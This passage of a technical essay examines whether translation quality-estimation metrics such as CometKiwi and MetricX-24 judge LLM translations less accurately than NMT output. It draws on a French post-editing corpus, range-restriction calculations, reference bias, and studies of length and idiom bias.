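The other systems' averages would hardly change, so DeepSeek-R1 would be almost level with the leaders. If tied candidates share a place and the numbering continues without a gap, last place is often seventh or eighth, so the correction is a little smaller and the result is closer to 4.17. DeepSeek-R1 also had the highest CometKiwi score more often than any other system, and was the sole top scorer on 1,042 segments, compared with 805 for MADLAD-400, so CometKiwi is very unlikely to have a strong general bias against it.

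A few refusals can also noticeably change a system's average MetricX-24 error score. Marmonier and colleagues report in the corpus paper that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.54 with the refused segments included, about the same as the small NLLB model, and 2.22 without them, the best of the nine. The difference implies an average score of about 14 on the refused segments.

Some of the mismatch remains after these corrections. Both QE models rate DeepSeek-R1 about the same as MADLAD-400 and NLLB-3.3B, but TER and COMET rate it much better than those two. Either the QE models underrate DeepSeek-R1, or TER and COMET overrate it because the reference is so often based on its output.

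The Llama results also show a smaller discrepancy. MetricX-24 scored NLLB-3.3B significantly better than the document-level Llama runs, although TER and COMET show no significant difference. This looks like a mild level bias in favour of NMT output. But the segment-level Llama run had no significant disadvantage on MetricX-24, so the problem may come more from translating whole documents. A scorer that receives only one sentence may slightly underrate a translation that fits its document. The authors also had to split each document translation back into segments, and about 5% of the documents needed manual repair. Any remaining misalignments would hurt the document-level runs on every measure, but perhaps not equally.

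### What the source sentence alone can predict

CometKiwi and COMET have related base models and learned from many of the same ratings, so their agreement may partly reflect shared errors. Another experiment in the same study gives an idea of how much of the agreement those errors could explain. Marmonier and colleagues tested twelve measures of how difficult a source sentence is to translate. Two were source-only Sentinel models, and the others included readability formulas, segment length, and syntactic tree height, which measures how deeply a sentence's phrases are nested.

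| Predictor | τ with COMET | τ with TER |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 0.30 to 0.46 | −0.05 to −0.16 |
| Segment length | −0.26 to −0.33 | Almost none |
| Tree height | −0.17 to −0.24 | Almost none |

Because a low TER is good, a high Sentinel score goes with a better translation in both columns.

Sentinel reached a τ of up to 0.46 with COMET without using the translation. CometKiwi, which does use it, averaged 0.49 for the NMT systems. A large part of CometKiwi's agreement with COMET could therefore, in principle, come from the English sentence alone.

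Some of that agreement is legitimate, because hard sentences tend to get worse translations. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that a Sentinel model outperformed all the other difficulty estimators tested and identified texts that modern systems translated poorly. But if difficulty fully explained the high correlation with COMET, one would expect Sentinel to predict TER reasonably well too, and its τ with TER never exceeded 0.16 in absolute value.

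The drop in correlation from COMET to TER is not an exact measure of the inflation, because TER is a cruder measure of quality and even a good predictor would correlate less with it. But if that were the only reason for the drop, the predictors should keep roughly the same order, and they don't. Sentinel predicted COMET far better than any other measure did. With TER, however, MT surprisal, which is based on how improbable the small NLLB model's translation is under that model, did at least as well as Sentinel for most systems, with a τ of 0.14 to 0.16. This is what one would expect if part of Sentinel's success with COMET came from their shared training.

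Segment length shows the same pattern. Marmonier and colleagues suspect that COMET learned to associate long source sentences with low ratings, although part of the contrast arises because TER divides the number of edits by the length of the reference.

Shared errors therefore make the 0.49 and the 0.43 hard to take at face value, but they probably don't explain the difference between the two. TER has no base model and no training data, and MetricX-24 still had a lower τ with it for LLMs than for NMT systems. In proportion, that gap is larger, with a fall of a quarter from 0.20 to 0.15 compared with an eighth from 0.49 to 0.43. If shared errors were the main cause, one would expect the opposite. (The comparison is imperfect because it also switches from one QE model to the other.)

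Marmonier and colleagues also tested whether LLM translations get worse towards the end of a long document, a problem that would affect DeepSeek-R1 in particular. They correlated each segment's position with its COMET score, then repeated this after subtracting the NMT systems' average score on the same segment, which removes much of the effect of difficult source sentences. The correlation (τ) went from −0.022 to −0.043 for Llama's standard document-level run and stayed at about −0.03 for DeepSeek-R1. These values are so close to zero that position hardly matters in practice.

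The authors interpret the stable value as a sign that the quality of DeepSeek-R1's translations depends less on how difficult the source is. If they are right, a QE model that relies partly on recognising difficult sentences would do worse on DeepSeek-R1, even if it detected translation errors equally well. This is only a possibility, since the evidence is small changes in tiny correlations.

### A reference based largely on one system

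WMT usually asks the translators who write its references to work from scratch, according to Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023), in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, so as to avoid references that began as machine output. A post-edited reference favours the system whose translation the editor started from. Suppose that two systems translate "The results were published the following year":

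- *Les résultats furent publiés l'année suivante*
- *Les résultats ont été publiés l'année suivante*

Both translations are correct and differ only in which past tense they use. If the editor picks the first and doesn't change it, its TER is 0. The second needs one substitution and one deletion to match the six-word reference, so its TER is 2/6, or 0.33.

The editors in the French project usually favoured DeepSeek-R1. Marmonier and colleagues report that the editors found its translation perfect in 2,503 segments, or 40.42% of the corpus, compared with 7–9% for the Llama runs and the two larger NMT models, and below 5% for OPUS-MT and the small NLLB model. The editors presumably also started from DeepSeek-R1's version in many segments that they then corrected, so well over 40% of the reference may derive from it.

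This explains part of DeepSeek-R1's large lead on TER. Its perfect translations score 0, so its average on the other 3,525 segments must be about 21. The same calculation for segment-level Llama gives about 28. Excluding perfect translations therefore reduces the lead from 14 points to about 7, but the two averages cover different segments, and those left for DeepSeek-R1 are probably harder than average.

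Marmonier and colleagues point out that the editors saw all nine candidates at once and often borrowed wording from those they had not selected. This makes TER more meaningful for the other systems. But where the editors accepted DeepSeek-R1's translation unchanged, every other system's TER measures only its distance from DeepSeek-R1's output.

The bias's effect on τ is less obvious. For DeepSeek-R1, TER often counts corrections that an editor actually made, so it should measure editing effort fairly accurately. For the other systems, it also counts harmless differences in wording, and this noise should lower τ. QE models should therefore have a higher τ for DeepSeek-R1 than for the other systems, but Marmonier and colleagues found the reverse with both criteria, so the choice of reference may hide part of the real difference.

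The many perfect translations have the opposite effect, because they create ties that lower the highest τ a QE model can reach. About 42% of DeepSeek-R1's translations in the analysis have a TER of 0, so about 17% of all pairs of its translations are tied on TER. Because the study's variant of τ corrects only partly for ties, a QE model that ordered every untied pair correctly and gave no equal scores itself would reach only 0.91 for DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 is only one of five entries in the LLM average, so the effect is much too small to explain the gap between 0.20 and 0.15.

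COMET is probably less sensitive than TER to where the reference came from. Vamvas and colleagues found that a version of Prism trained on human ratings worked better with machine-translated references than the original Prism did. COMET is also trained on human ratings, and it uses the source as well as the reference. It may still favour DeepSeek-R1 to some extent, since an exact copy of the reference should get a very high score.

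The problem extends beyond this study. WMT26 announced that all the references in its evaluation task would be machine translations, either post-edited by humans or selected and reviewed by an automatic procedure.

### What the editors could see

The editors could see the CometKiwi scores, which could have steered them towards high-scoring candidates. The reference would then resemble those candidates, and CometKiwi would appear more accurate than it is. There is little sign of this, since DeepSeek-R1's translation was perfect in 40% of segments but had the highest CometKiwi score in only 24%. The editors could not see the MetricX-24 scores, so this problem does not apply to that metric.

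The system names are a more serious concern. Marmonier and colleagues acknowledge a possible "halo effect", in which DeepSeek-R1's good record on difficult terms could have inclined the editors to choose it later. When several candidates were equally good, a small preference would have been enough to decide which became the reference. The halo effect is less likely to have affected the terminology, which the editors checked against outside sources.

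Typography could also distort the scores. OLDI's *Dataset card* states that the French text uses straight apostrophes throughout, and apostrophes are very common in French, as in *l'eau* and *d'un*. The TER software ran without text normalisation, so a system that wrote *l'eau* with a curly apostrophe would get an error for the whole word. The editors also noticed that CometKiwi tended to reward trivial features such as the type of apostrophe or hyphen. If the nine systems differ in their typography, some of the disagreement between QE scores and TER has nothing to do with translation. Repeating the analysis with all apostrophes and hyphens converted to one form would test this, and it would take little work because Marmonier and colleagues have released their data and code.

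### Does the kind of system explain the difference?

Marmonier and colleagues base their case for an architectural effect on the segment-level Llama run, whose correlations resembled those of the document-level runs despite its shorter context. But this run still had up to five earlier segments as context, while the NMT systems had none. Its prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step before translating, whereas the document-level prompts included an instruction to output only the translation. The segment-level and document-level runs therefore differ in reasoning as well as context, and the effects of these two differences could partly cancel out. Having Llama translate single sentences without context or reasoning would be a more informative test.

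The authors also suspect that the QE models lack the factual knowledge to judge technical terms, an explanation that has little to do with model architecture. One segment in the corpus reads "Lancet windows were supplanted by multiple lights separated by geometrical bar-tracery". The lights here are window openings, which the reference translates as *baies*. A translation with *lumières*, the ordinary word for lights, would be fluent and literal but wrong, and a QE model may not recognise the mistake. If a strong LLM makes few errors in grammar or basic meaning, most of its errors could be of this sort. OPUS-MT presumably makes more errors that are easier to detect.

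This explanation fits DeepSeek-R1 well, since its command of rare terms impressed the editors. It less clearly fits Llama, which needed about as much editing as the better NMT systems. If the explanation is right, the gap should shrink on everyday text, but the study can't test this because its corpus consists of encyclopedia articles. The study also covers only translation from English into French, and the authors caution that the result may not hold for other languages, subjects or LLMs.

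Mistakes in the English text may have added to the disagreement. One source sentence has "prospectively" where the writer meant "respectively", and the editors corrected this to *respectivement*. A translation that makes the same correction is closer to the reference, but CometKiwi might score it lower because it compares the translation only with the faulty English. LLMs may be more likely than NMT systems to make such corrections, although the study did not test this.

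The most useful comparison in the data is between MADLAD-400 and the segment-level Llama run, because their translations are almost equally good. Their TER scores are 26.7 and 26.1, their COMET scores are 0.896 and 0.898, and neither difference is significant. If the kind of system matters apart from translation quality, the QE models should have a clearly lower τ for Llama than for MADLAD-400. The NMT average of 0.49 does not fairly represent MADLAD-400, because it includes OPUS-MT and the small NLLB model, which are much weaker.

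The average τ is about 0.477 for the three NMT systems other than OPUS-MT and about 0.455 for the four Llama runs. If τ tends to be higher for weaker systems, as the results for OPUS-MT and DeepSeek-R1 suggest, the value for MADLAD-400 is probably somewhat below 0.477. The difference between an NMT system and an LLM of equal quality could then be 0.02 or less, which is equivalent to ranking about one pair of segments in a hundred differently.

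## Whether better translations alone lower the correlation

QE models could have a lower τ for LLMs because LLMs translate better. When nearly all of a system's translations are good, they differ little in quality, so errors of a given size in the QE score put more pairs in the wrong order. This range restriction would affect a strong NMT system just as much. In the French post-editing data, it could explain most of the gap in τ between NMT systems and LLMs when quality is measured with COMET. It explains much less of the gap with TER, unless TER is a very noisy measure of quality.

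### How a narrower spread lowers a correlation

*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, illustrates the effect with 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. Their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.66, but the correlation is only 0.43 among those who scored above 1,200 on the SAT. The tests are the same in both calculations, but the standard deviation of the SAT scores is about half as large in the selected group.

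The size of the drop follows from a simple model. Let a QE score be the true quality plus an independent error, and choose the scale so that the QE score has a variance of 1. If its correlation with quality is r, quality contributes r² of the variance and error contributes 1 − r². Now take a second system whose quality has a standard deviation u times as large, and leave the error as it was. Quality then contributes only u²r², and the correlation becomes

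r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

For the entrance tests, r = 0.66 and u = 0.51 give 0.41, close to the actual 0.43.

Psychologists usually apply this formula in the other direction, to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives that version under its usual name, Thorndike Case 2. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) explains that the formula assumes a linear relationship and errors that are equally large at every level. It also assumes that people were selected on one of the two scores themselves, which Le and Schmidt (2006) call rare in practice. Nobody selected the French translations by quality, so here the formula only estimates what τ would be if the spread of quality changed and nothing else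 did.

Because the formula uses Pearson's r, one first has to convert τ:

r = sin(πτ/2)

This holds for normally distributed scores and, as *ROCKET* (2015) notes, for the wider family of elliptical distributions. It also holds if either scale is stretched in a way that preserves the order of the scores, because τ depends only on order. But such stretching can change the ratio u. For example, stretching the top of the COMET scale would change the standard deviations and therefore the estimate.

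### An estimate for the French translations

Marmonier and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each system's average COMET score, which is enough to calculate the standard deviation of the scores. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by 77.6 (√6,028). OPUS-MT's interval runs from 0.8709 to 0.8750. Half its width is 0.00205, so the standard deviation is 0.00205 × 77.6 / 1.96, or about 0.081. The same calculation gives 0.052 for DeepSeek-R1. Rounding in the published intervals could shift either value by 0.002.

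The estimates that follow are not in their paper. They apply the formula to the published intervals, starting from CometKiwi's τ of 0.53 for OPUS-MT:

1. Converting τ gives r = sin(0.53π/2) = 0.74.
2. The ratio of the spreads is u = 0.052/0.081, or about 0.63.
3. The formula then gives r′ = 0.57.
4. Converting back with τ = (2/π) arcsin r′ gives 0.39.

Marmonier and colleagues found a τ of 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The difference in spread therefore accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.20 fall and leaves 0.06 unexplained.

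The average standard deviation is 0.069 for the NMT systems and 0.061 for the LLMs. This difference in spread alone would lower τ from 0.49 to 0.45. The reported drop is to 0.43, so spread could explain about two thirds of the gap.

The same calculation, again starting from OPUS-MT, gives an expected τ for every system:

| System | Standard deviation of COMET | τ expected from spread alone |
|---|---|---|
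| OPUS-MT | 0.081 | 0.53 (starting point) |
| Llama, document and Wikipedia | 0.075 | 0.51 |
| NLLB-600M | 0.073 | 0.50 |
| NLLB-3.3B | 0.061 | 0.44 |
| MADLAD-400-3B | 0.061 | 0.44 |
| Llama, document | 0.061 | 0.44 |
| Llama, document, no guidelines | 0.061 | 0.44 |
| Llama, segment | 0.057 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.052 | 0.39 |

According to this table, the four Llama runs should average 0.45, and the published group figures imply 0.455. The three NMT systems other than OPUS-MT should average 0.46, and the published figures imply about 0.48. Only DeepSeek-R1 is far from its expected value. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the difference in correlation that spread doesn't explain comes from that one model, and there is little sign that the predictors misjudge LLM translations in general.

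MADLAD-400 and the segment-level Llama run translate about equally well, and according to the table, their expected values differ by 0.02. The group averages suggested an equally large difference between an NMT system and an LLM of equal quality. But given how the intervals are rounded, 0.02 is barely distinguishable from zero.

### How far to trust the estimate

COMET scores are probably skewed, with most translations near the top and a long tail of bad ones. A few terrible translations can raise the standard deviation a lot but hardly affect τ, which weights every pair equally. In the TER scores, for example, the small NLLB model's interval implies a standard deviation of about 72 points, while all the other systems have between 16 and 21. A handful of translations far longer than their references could produce that.

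If OPUS-MT's wide COMET spread also comes from a few very bad translations, its ordinary translations have a spread below 0.081, and range restriction explains less of the fall. It explains more if DeepSeek-R1 has the more extreme tail. Even mild skew can make corrections for range restriction inaccurate. In *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?*, Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017) used test scores from 1,208 Scottish schoolchildren, some of whom took part in a follow-up at age 77. The standard corrections did not recover the full group's correlations well from those of the participants, because the scores departed slightly from a normal distribution. The 0.39 could plausibly be off by several hundredths.

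The assumption of constant error is also doubtful. CometKiwi might make smaller errors on good translations, and then a narrow spread of quality would lower the correlation less. Or it might be particularly bad at telling good translations apart.

COMET's own errors make the estimate understate how much a narrower spread in quality lowers the correlation. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.03 for both systems and are independent of CometKiwi's errors, DeepSeek-R1's true spread is 0.55 times that of OPUS-MT, not 0.63. The narrower spread alone would then lower τ from 0.53 to 0.32, slightly below the 0.33 observed. Modest errors in COMET could therefore mean that the narrower spread explains the whole fall.

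However, DeepSeek-R1's narrow spread may partly reflect the choice of reference rather than the quality of its translations, because about 40% of them are identical to the reference. With an independent reference, the COMET scores of those translations might have varied more. The narrow spread would lower τ in this dataset whatever its cause.

The results for MetricX-24 and TER fit the explanation less well. Leaving out the small NLLB model, whose TER spread is meaningless, the average standard deviation of TER is 19.3 for the NMT systems and 18.4 for the LLMs. This difference would lower τ only from 0.20 to 0.19, but the reported value is 0.15. The estimate falls to 0.16 only if edits unrelated to quality contribute a standard deviation of 15 points, or about 60% of TER's variance. That is a lot of noise, but it is possible for a measure that penalises every harmless synonym. The TER result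 is therefore the better evidence that something besides spread lowers τ for LLMs.

### A prediction for one of the Llama runs

Comparing two runs of the same Llama model allows a sharper test. The run with the Wikipedia article in its prompt has almost the same average COMET score as the standard document-level run. But its scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.075 compared with 0.061, and they also vary more than the small NLLB model's. If the spread of scores determines τ, CometKiwi should reach about 0.51 on the Wikipedia run and 0.44 on the standard one. If the kind of system determines τ, the two values should be about equal.

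With 6,028 segments, a difference of 0.07 would clearly exceed sampling error. The group averages pool all the Llama runs, so detecting it requires the correlations for the separate systems. A high τ for the Wikipedia run would be strong evidence against a general difficulty in judging LLM output.

A low τ would be harder to interpret. The model may sometimes have followed the French article instead of the English sentence and produced a few translations with very low scores, which could widen the standard deviation without raising τ much. It would therefore help to compare the middle halves of the two distributions as well, since a few failures barely affect them.

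### Translations of Galen by three LLMs

A correlation can fall sharply even when every translation comes from an LLM. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Ten came from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two modern English translations. The other ten came from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English.

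At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had produced it, then settled their disagreements. Each translation's score is 100 minus its MQM penalty points per 100 words, and a critical error adds 25 penalty points. Zainaldin and colleagues then correlated these scores with seven automatic metrics, including COMET.

| | *On Mixtures* | Drug recipes |
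|---|---|---|
| Average expert score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Standard deviation | 4.8 | 26.2 |
| Correlation with COMET (r) | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with BERTScore (r) | −0.10 | 0.85 |

No metric correlated significantly with the expert scores for *On Mixtures*, where nearly all the translations were good. Over both texts together, COMET's correlation was 0.60. Someone who saw only that figure would think COMET a moderately good judge of LLM translations, and would not know that it was no help with one of the two texts.

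The formula predicts much of this drop. With r = 0.62 and u = 4.8/26.2, it gives a correlation of 0.14 for *On Mixtures*. The observed correlation is −0.07, but with only 30 translations of each text, its 95% interval runs from about −0.42 to 0.30, which includes both 0.14 and zero.

Two recipe passages full of rare plant and mineral names account for most of the wide spread in recipe scores. On one of them, GPT-5 scored 0, Claude 21.8 and Gemini 65.8. Without these two passages, the recipes average 91.4 with a standard deviation of 7.5. But the two passages don't seem to fully explain COMET's success on the recipes. Its rank correlation there was 0.65, and it would have been only about 0.48 if COMET had ranked the six translations of these passages last and ordered the other 24 at random.

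COMET's scores were also an unreliable sign of bad translations, even when they correlated well with the experts' scores. The experts scored the two very badly translated passages about 57 points below the other recipe passages, but COMET's average fell only from 77.3 to 72.5 out of 100. COMET gave 73.3 to a GPT-5 translation that the experts scored 0.

The comparison is an imperfect test of range restriction because the two texts differ in more than spread. Their subjects differ, and COMET could use either of two published references for *On Mixtures* but only one, written by a member of the team, for the recipes. The study also included no QE models or NMT systems. Still, the same three LLMs translated both texts, so the kind of system cannot explain why COMET did so much better on one than on the other.

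### Earlier evidence on good translations

In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness using English–German MQM ratings from WMT 2023, when most systems in translation contests were still NMT systems. For each source, they correlated each evaluator's scores with the ratings across different systems' translations, then averaged the correlations over sources. They repeated this for sources where every translation was free of major errors. The table shows the average Spearman rank correlations, which are not on the same scale as τ.

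| Evaluator | All translations | Only high-quality translations |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| CometKiwi | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.456 | 0.327 |
| MetricX-23, no reference | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.462 | 0.368 |

The second column uses fewer sources, so Agrawal and colleagues drew random samples of the same size for the first. Sample size therefore does not explain the drop in correlation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the correlation drops because the high-quality translations' scores fall in too narrow a range, from 0 to just under 5 penalty points, and many are tied.

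Range restriction alone would not produce such unequal drops, though. All the evaluators scored the same translations, so correlations that started near 0.46 should have ended at similar values. But COMET's fell to 0.20, and GEMBA-MQM's only to 0.37. Ties may explain part of this. GEMBA-MQM lists errors, so it can easily give two translations the same score, as human raters often do. (It was also lenient towards GPT-4, the model it runs on.) But ties would not explain why CometKiwi-XXL, a much larger relative of CometKiwi that outputs a continuous score, also kept far more of its correlation than CometKiwi did.

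Some evaluators therefore seem to be especially poor at telling good translations apart, beyond what a narrower spread would cause. That weakness would lower τ most for the best system, whether or not it is an LLM. It could explain the missing 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1 even if the evaluators have no special difficulty with LLM output. It also fits Marmonier and colleagues' suggestion that QE models detect errors in mediocre translations better than fine differences between good ones.

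An older version of the problem appeared in comparisons of whole systems. Ma and colleagues reported that the leading metrics at WMT 2019 correlated with human ratings at up to 0.9 across all systems, but that the correlations fell sharply among the few best. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) followed up on these results and found the same problem in groups of systems at other quality levels and in random groups. The small number of systems is therefore probably much of the cause. Four systems can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a metric that output random numbers would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them perfectly.

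The same paper cites a contrary result for single sentences, from Fomicheva and Specia (2019), who found that metrics distinguished high-quality translations from one another better than they distinguished low-quality ones. Many metrics of that period counted words shared with the reference, so they may have had little basis for scoring translations that shared hardly any. The metrics' errors evidently varied with translation quality, which is another reason to treat the formula's results as approximate.

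Recent QE models also give different systems very similar average scores. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), the average human scores for nine systems span 12.3 points on a 100-point scale. The average scores from CometKiwi-XXL span only 5.6% of its scale, and those from the largest MetricX-24 QE model span 3.4%. The paper warns that this makes agreement with human rankings sensitive to noise. A narrow range is a problem when the random errors in the averages are large compared with the differences between them. Narrowness alone is harmless, since dividing every score by ten would leave the ranking unchanged.

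### What a quality-matched comparison would need

As a first step, one could use the existing French data to draw a sample of OPUS-MT segments whose COMET scores have the same distribution as DeepSeek-R1's, and recompute τ for that sample. This requires neither the formula nor any assumption about normal distributions. If τ fell to about 0.33, spread would be enough to explain the difference between these two systems. If it stayed near 0.39 or higher, something else would have to explain the rest. Repeating the test with TER would show whether the weaker result for that criterion holds.

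A conclusive comparison needs human ratings, because matching translations by COMET score carries COMET's errors into the match. It also has to match the whole distribution of quality, since two systems with the same average can differ in spread, as the Llama runs do. The neatest design would keep only source sentences for which an NMT translation and an LLM translation received the same human rating. Both sets would then have the same ratings and sources, so difficult sentences could not favour either set.

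Each translation would need two independent ratings, one for matching and one to compare with the predictor's scores. Suppose NMT translations average 70, LLM translations average 90, and we match pairs that both scored 80. Some of the NMT translations scored 80 because a rater was generous, and some of the LLM translations because a rater was harsh. The LLM translations in these pairs would therefore still tend to be better, but only a second rating would show this.

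The comparison should also include more systems than the French study did. With four NMT systems and four LLMs, all four LLMs would have the lowest τ values by chance only 1 time in 70. About 1,500 matched pairs should be enough to detect a gap of 0.06 between two systems if τ is near 0.45. With a gap of 0.02, it would take about 6,000 pairs to reach two standard errors.

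## Controlled tests of what the evaluators notice

A correlation on ordinary translations depends partly on how much they differ in quality. Some experiments avoid this problem by fixing the quality beforehand. They give an evaluator a correct and an incorrect translation of the same sentence, or two equally good translations, and record which one scores higher. In one such test, evaluators were more accurate on LLM translations than on NMT ones, the reverse of the French result. Other tests show that QE models give unfairly low scores to long texts and correct renderings of idioms. Those faults would disadvantage LLMs only if LLM translations are longer or freer than NMT ones.

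### Pairs of correct and incorrect translations

*Machine Translation Metrics are better in evaluating Linguistic Errors on LLMs* (Avramidis, Manakhimova and colleagues, 2024) uses English sentences that each test one linguistic feature, such as negation or an ambiguous word. WMT contestants had translated these sentences between 2019 and 2024, and linguists, helped by search patterns, had marked each translation as correct or incorrect. The researchers paired a correct and an incorrect translation of the same sentence, forming 39,463 English–German and 30,108 English–Russian pairs. Each metric scored the two translations separately and got the pair right if it gave the incorrect one a lower score. The table shows the share of pairs that the four best metrics got right.

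| Metric | Both NMT | One NMT, one LLM | Both LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 73.2% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | 72.3% | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| MetaMetrics | 70.8% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| XCOMET | 69.7% | 77.6% | 79.1% |

Accuracy rises by 6 to 9 points from left to right, whereas it should fall if metrics trained mostly on ratings of older systems were generally worse at judging LLM output. Avramidis and colleagues conclude that LLMs make fewer errors but that metrics detect those errors more easily, and they leave the reason open. The LLM errors may have been more serious.

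The result is weaker evidence about QE models, because all four metrics used a reference. The references were machine translations from the same pool as the correct translation in each pair. A metric could therefore get a pair right just because the correct translation resembled the reference. If correct LLM translations resemble the references more than correct NMT translations do, LLM pairs would be easier for that reason alone.

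References made a large difference in some categories. For English–German names and technical terms, MetricX-24 was right in 74.2% of pairs with a reference, while its reference-free version was right in 55.3%. CometKiwi was right in 50.2%, which is no better than guessing. For English–Russian, the figures were 82.8%, 72.2% and 71.3%. These results support the suspicion from the French study that QE models lack the knowledge to judge technical terms. The mix of categories therefore matters too, because if more of the NMT pairs tested names and terms, those pairs would be harder to judge whatever system had produced them.

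CometKiwi's overall result was weak too. Averaged over the English–German categories, it was right in 73.7% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for the Sentinel metric that receives only the translation. An evaluator can evidently spot many of the incorrect translations without comparing them with the source. The study doesn't report separate NMT and LLM figures for any QE model.

The mixed pairs could reveal a level bias, but only if one separates the pairs in which the NMT translation is correct from those in which the LLM translation is. Suppose the score difference between the correct and the incorrect translation is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.75 standard deviations. The metric then gets 77.3% of pairs right, as MetricX-24 did. Now let it add 0.25 standard deviations to every NMT translation:

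- When the NMT translation is correct, the mean difference grows to 1.00 and accuracy rises to 84.1%.
- When the LLM translation is correct, the mean difference shrinks to 0.50 and accuracy falls to 69.1%.

With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, overall accuracy is 76.6%, less than a percentage point below the unbiased metric's. Overall accuracy would therefore hide a bias that makes accuracy differ by 15 points between the two kinds.

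The pooled figures still allow a rough check. LLMs probably produced the correct translation in most mixed pairs, since they were the stronger systems by 2024. A strong bias towards NMT output should then lower accuracy on these pairs, perhaps below the midpoint between the other two columns. For all four metrics, accuracy is above the midpoint, by between 0.8 and 4.5 points. This is weak evidence against such a bias, because mixed pairs may be easier for other reasons, for instance if the correct LLM translation is also better than the incorrect NMT one in ways unrelated to the feature under test. Separating the mixed pairs by which system produced the correct translation would settle the question, and the researchers must already have that information.

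The result doesn't directly contradict the French study either, because a QE model could rank two translations of one sentence well and still rank one LLM's translations of different sentences poorly.

### Lower scores for longer texts

*Penalizing Length* tests whether a score stays the same when a translation gets longer but not worse. It uses professionally revised human translations in ten language pairs and treats them as free of errors. It takes five passages from each document. The first is a single segment of one or two sentences, and each later passage adds the next segment. An evaluator without a length bias should give all five passages about the same score.

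When the text grew from one segment to five, MetricX-24 scores without a reference fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the language. CometKiwi scores fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points. MetricX-24 scores were lower for the five-segment passage than for the first segment in about 80% of the 472 documents. Two LLM judges built on Gemini showed similar drops, so the problem isn't limited to regression models.

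Part of the MetricX drop may be justified. An MQM score adds up penalties, and on this scale a minor error lowers the score by 4 points. If the revised translations contain one minor error in every four segments, adding four segments should lower the score by 4 points. Professional raters often disagree about minor errors, so that rate is plausible. This justification applies less to CometKiwi, which was trained to predict overall ratings instead of a sum of penalties.

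A second experiment compares translations of the same text. Qwen3.5-9B, a small LLM, rewrote human translations of 200 to 500 tokens (word pieces) several times. The researchers kept pairs of rewrites that had similar reference-based MetricX scores and that two bilingual raters found equally good. They then counted how often the shorter rewrite scored higher, which should happen half the time.

| | From English | Into English |
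|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, no reference | 56.0% | 51.7% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |

Results vary widely around these averages. CometKiwi scored the shorter translation higher in 75.7% of Japanese–English pairs but in only 41.8% of English–German ones. For English–French, MetricX-24 did so in 60.9% of pairs and CometKiwi in 57.5%, but the standard error is over 5 points because there were fewer than 90 pairs. The preference for shorter translations is clear in some languages, mostly when translating into English, but it is not a general rule.

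The likely cause is the training data. Error-free long passages are rare in the WMT ratings and become rarer as length increases, so a model can learn that length itself predicts errors. Larger models didn't help. In translation from English, the preference for the shorter translation was 51.6% for the smallest MetricX-24 and 54.7% for the largest. The researchers then trained a version to predict errors per unit of length and multiplied its output by the length. This version lost less on passages longer than three segments.

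Whether the length bias hurts LLMs depends mostly on how evaluators divide the text. If they score a five-segment LLM translation in one piece but score an NMT translation of the same text sentence by sentence and average the results, the LLM could lose 4 to 8 points on MetricX-24 for reasons unrelated to quality. In the French study, the average MetricX-24 scores of all nine systems lay within 0.49 points on the metric's own 25-point scale, or about 2 points in 100, so a mismatch in segmentation could easily reverse the ranking. The French study avoided this by splitting every document translation back into segments. The length penalty therefore can't explain why its document-level Llama runs scored slightly worse on MetricX-24.

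When both translations are split in the same way, the penalty applies to both, but smaller effects could remain. For example, LLMs are sometimes wordy, and a wordy but correct translation may lose to a shorter one. *Penalizing Length* compares only human translations and LLM rewrites, so it doesn't show how often LLM translations are longer than NMT ones.

Length also seems to lower the scores of good translations more than those of seriously flawed ones. When the researchers put a major error into the first segment, MetricX-24's score changed less as they added correct text. This would narrow the score gap between strong and weak systems on long passages. The stronger system is now usually an LLM, but a strong NMT system's score would fall just as much.

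### Literal renderings of idioms

Idioms are a simple way to test whether a QE model rewards word-for-word translation, because the literal version is usually wrong. In "He only cleans his apartment once in a blue moon", the idiom translated literally into French is *une fois dans une lune bleue*, which is nonsense. An idiomatic version is *tous les 36 du mois* ("every 36th of the month"). For *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) wrote or collected 163 English sentences like this one, each with a literal and an idiomatic translation into one of nine languages. They also joined the sentences into 1,200 longer segments for each language.

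The main measure is the average score of the literal translations divided by that of the idiomatic ones, with the ratio inverted for MetricX because its lower scores are better. A value above 1 means the evaluator rates the literal translations better on average. A further test used four versions of each three-sentence segment, with zero to three sentences translated literally. Kendall's τ measured how well the scores ranked these versions from most to least idiomatic.

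| Evaluator | Ratio, French | Languages with a ratio above 1 | τ, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | 1.22 | 9 of 9 | −0.55 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 1.25 | 4 of 9 | −0.28 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.97 | 2 of 9 | −0.01 |
| MetricX-23 XXL | 1.40 | 8 of 9 | −0.35 |
| MetricX-24 Large | 1.20 | 7 of 9 | −0.29 |
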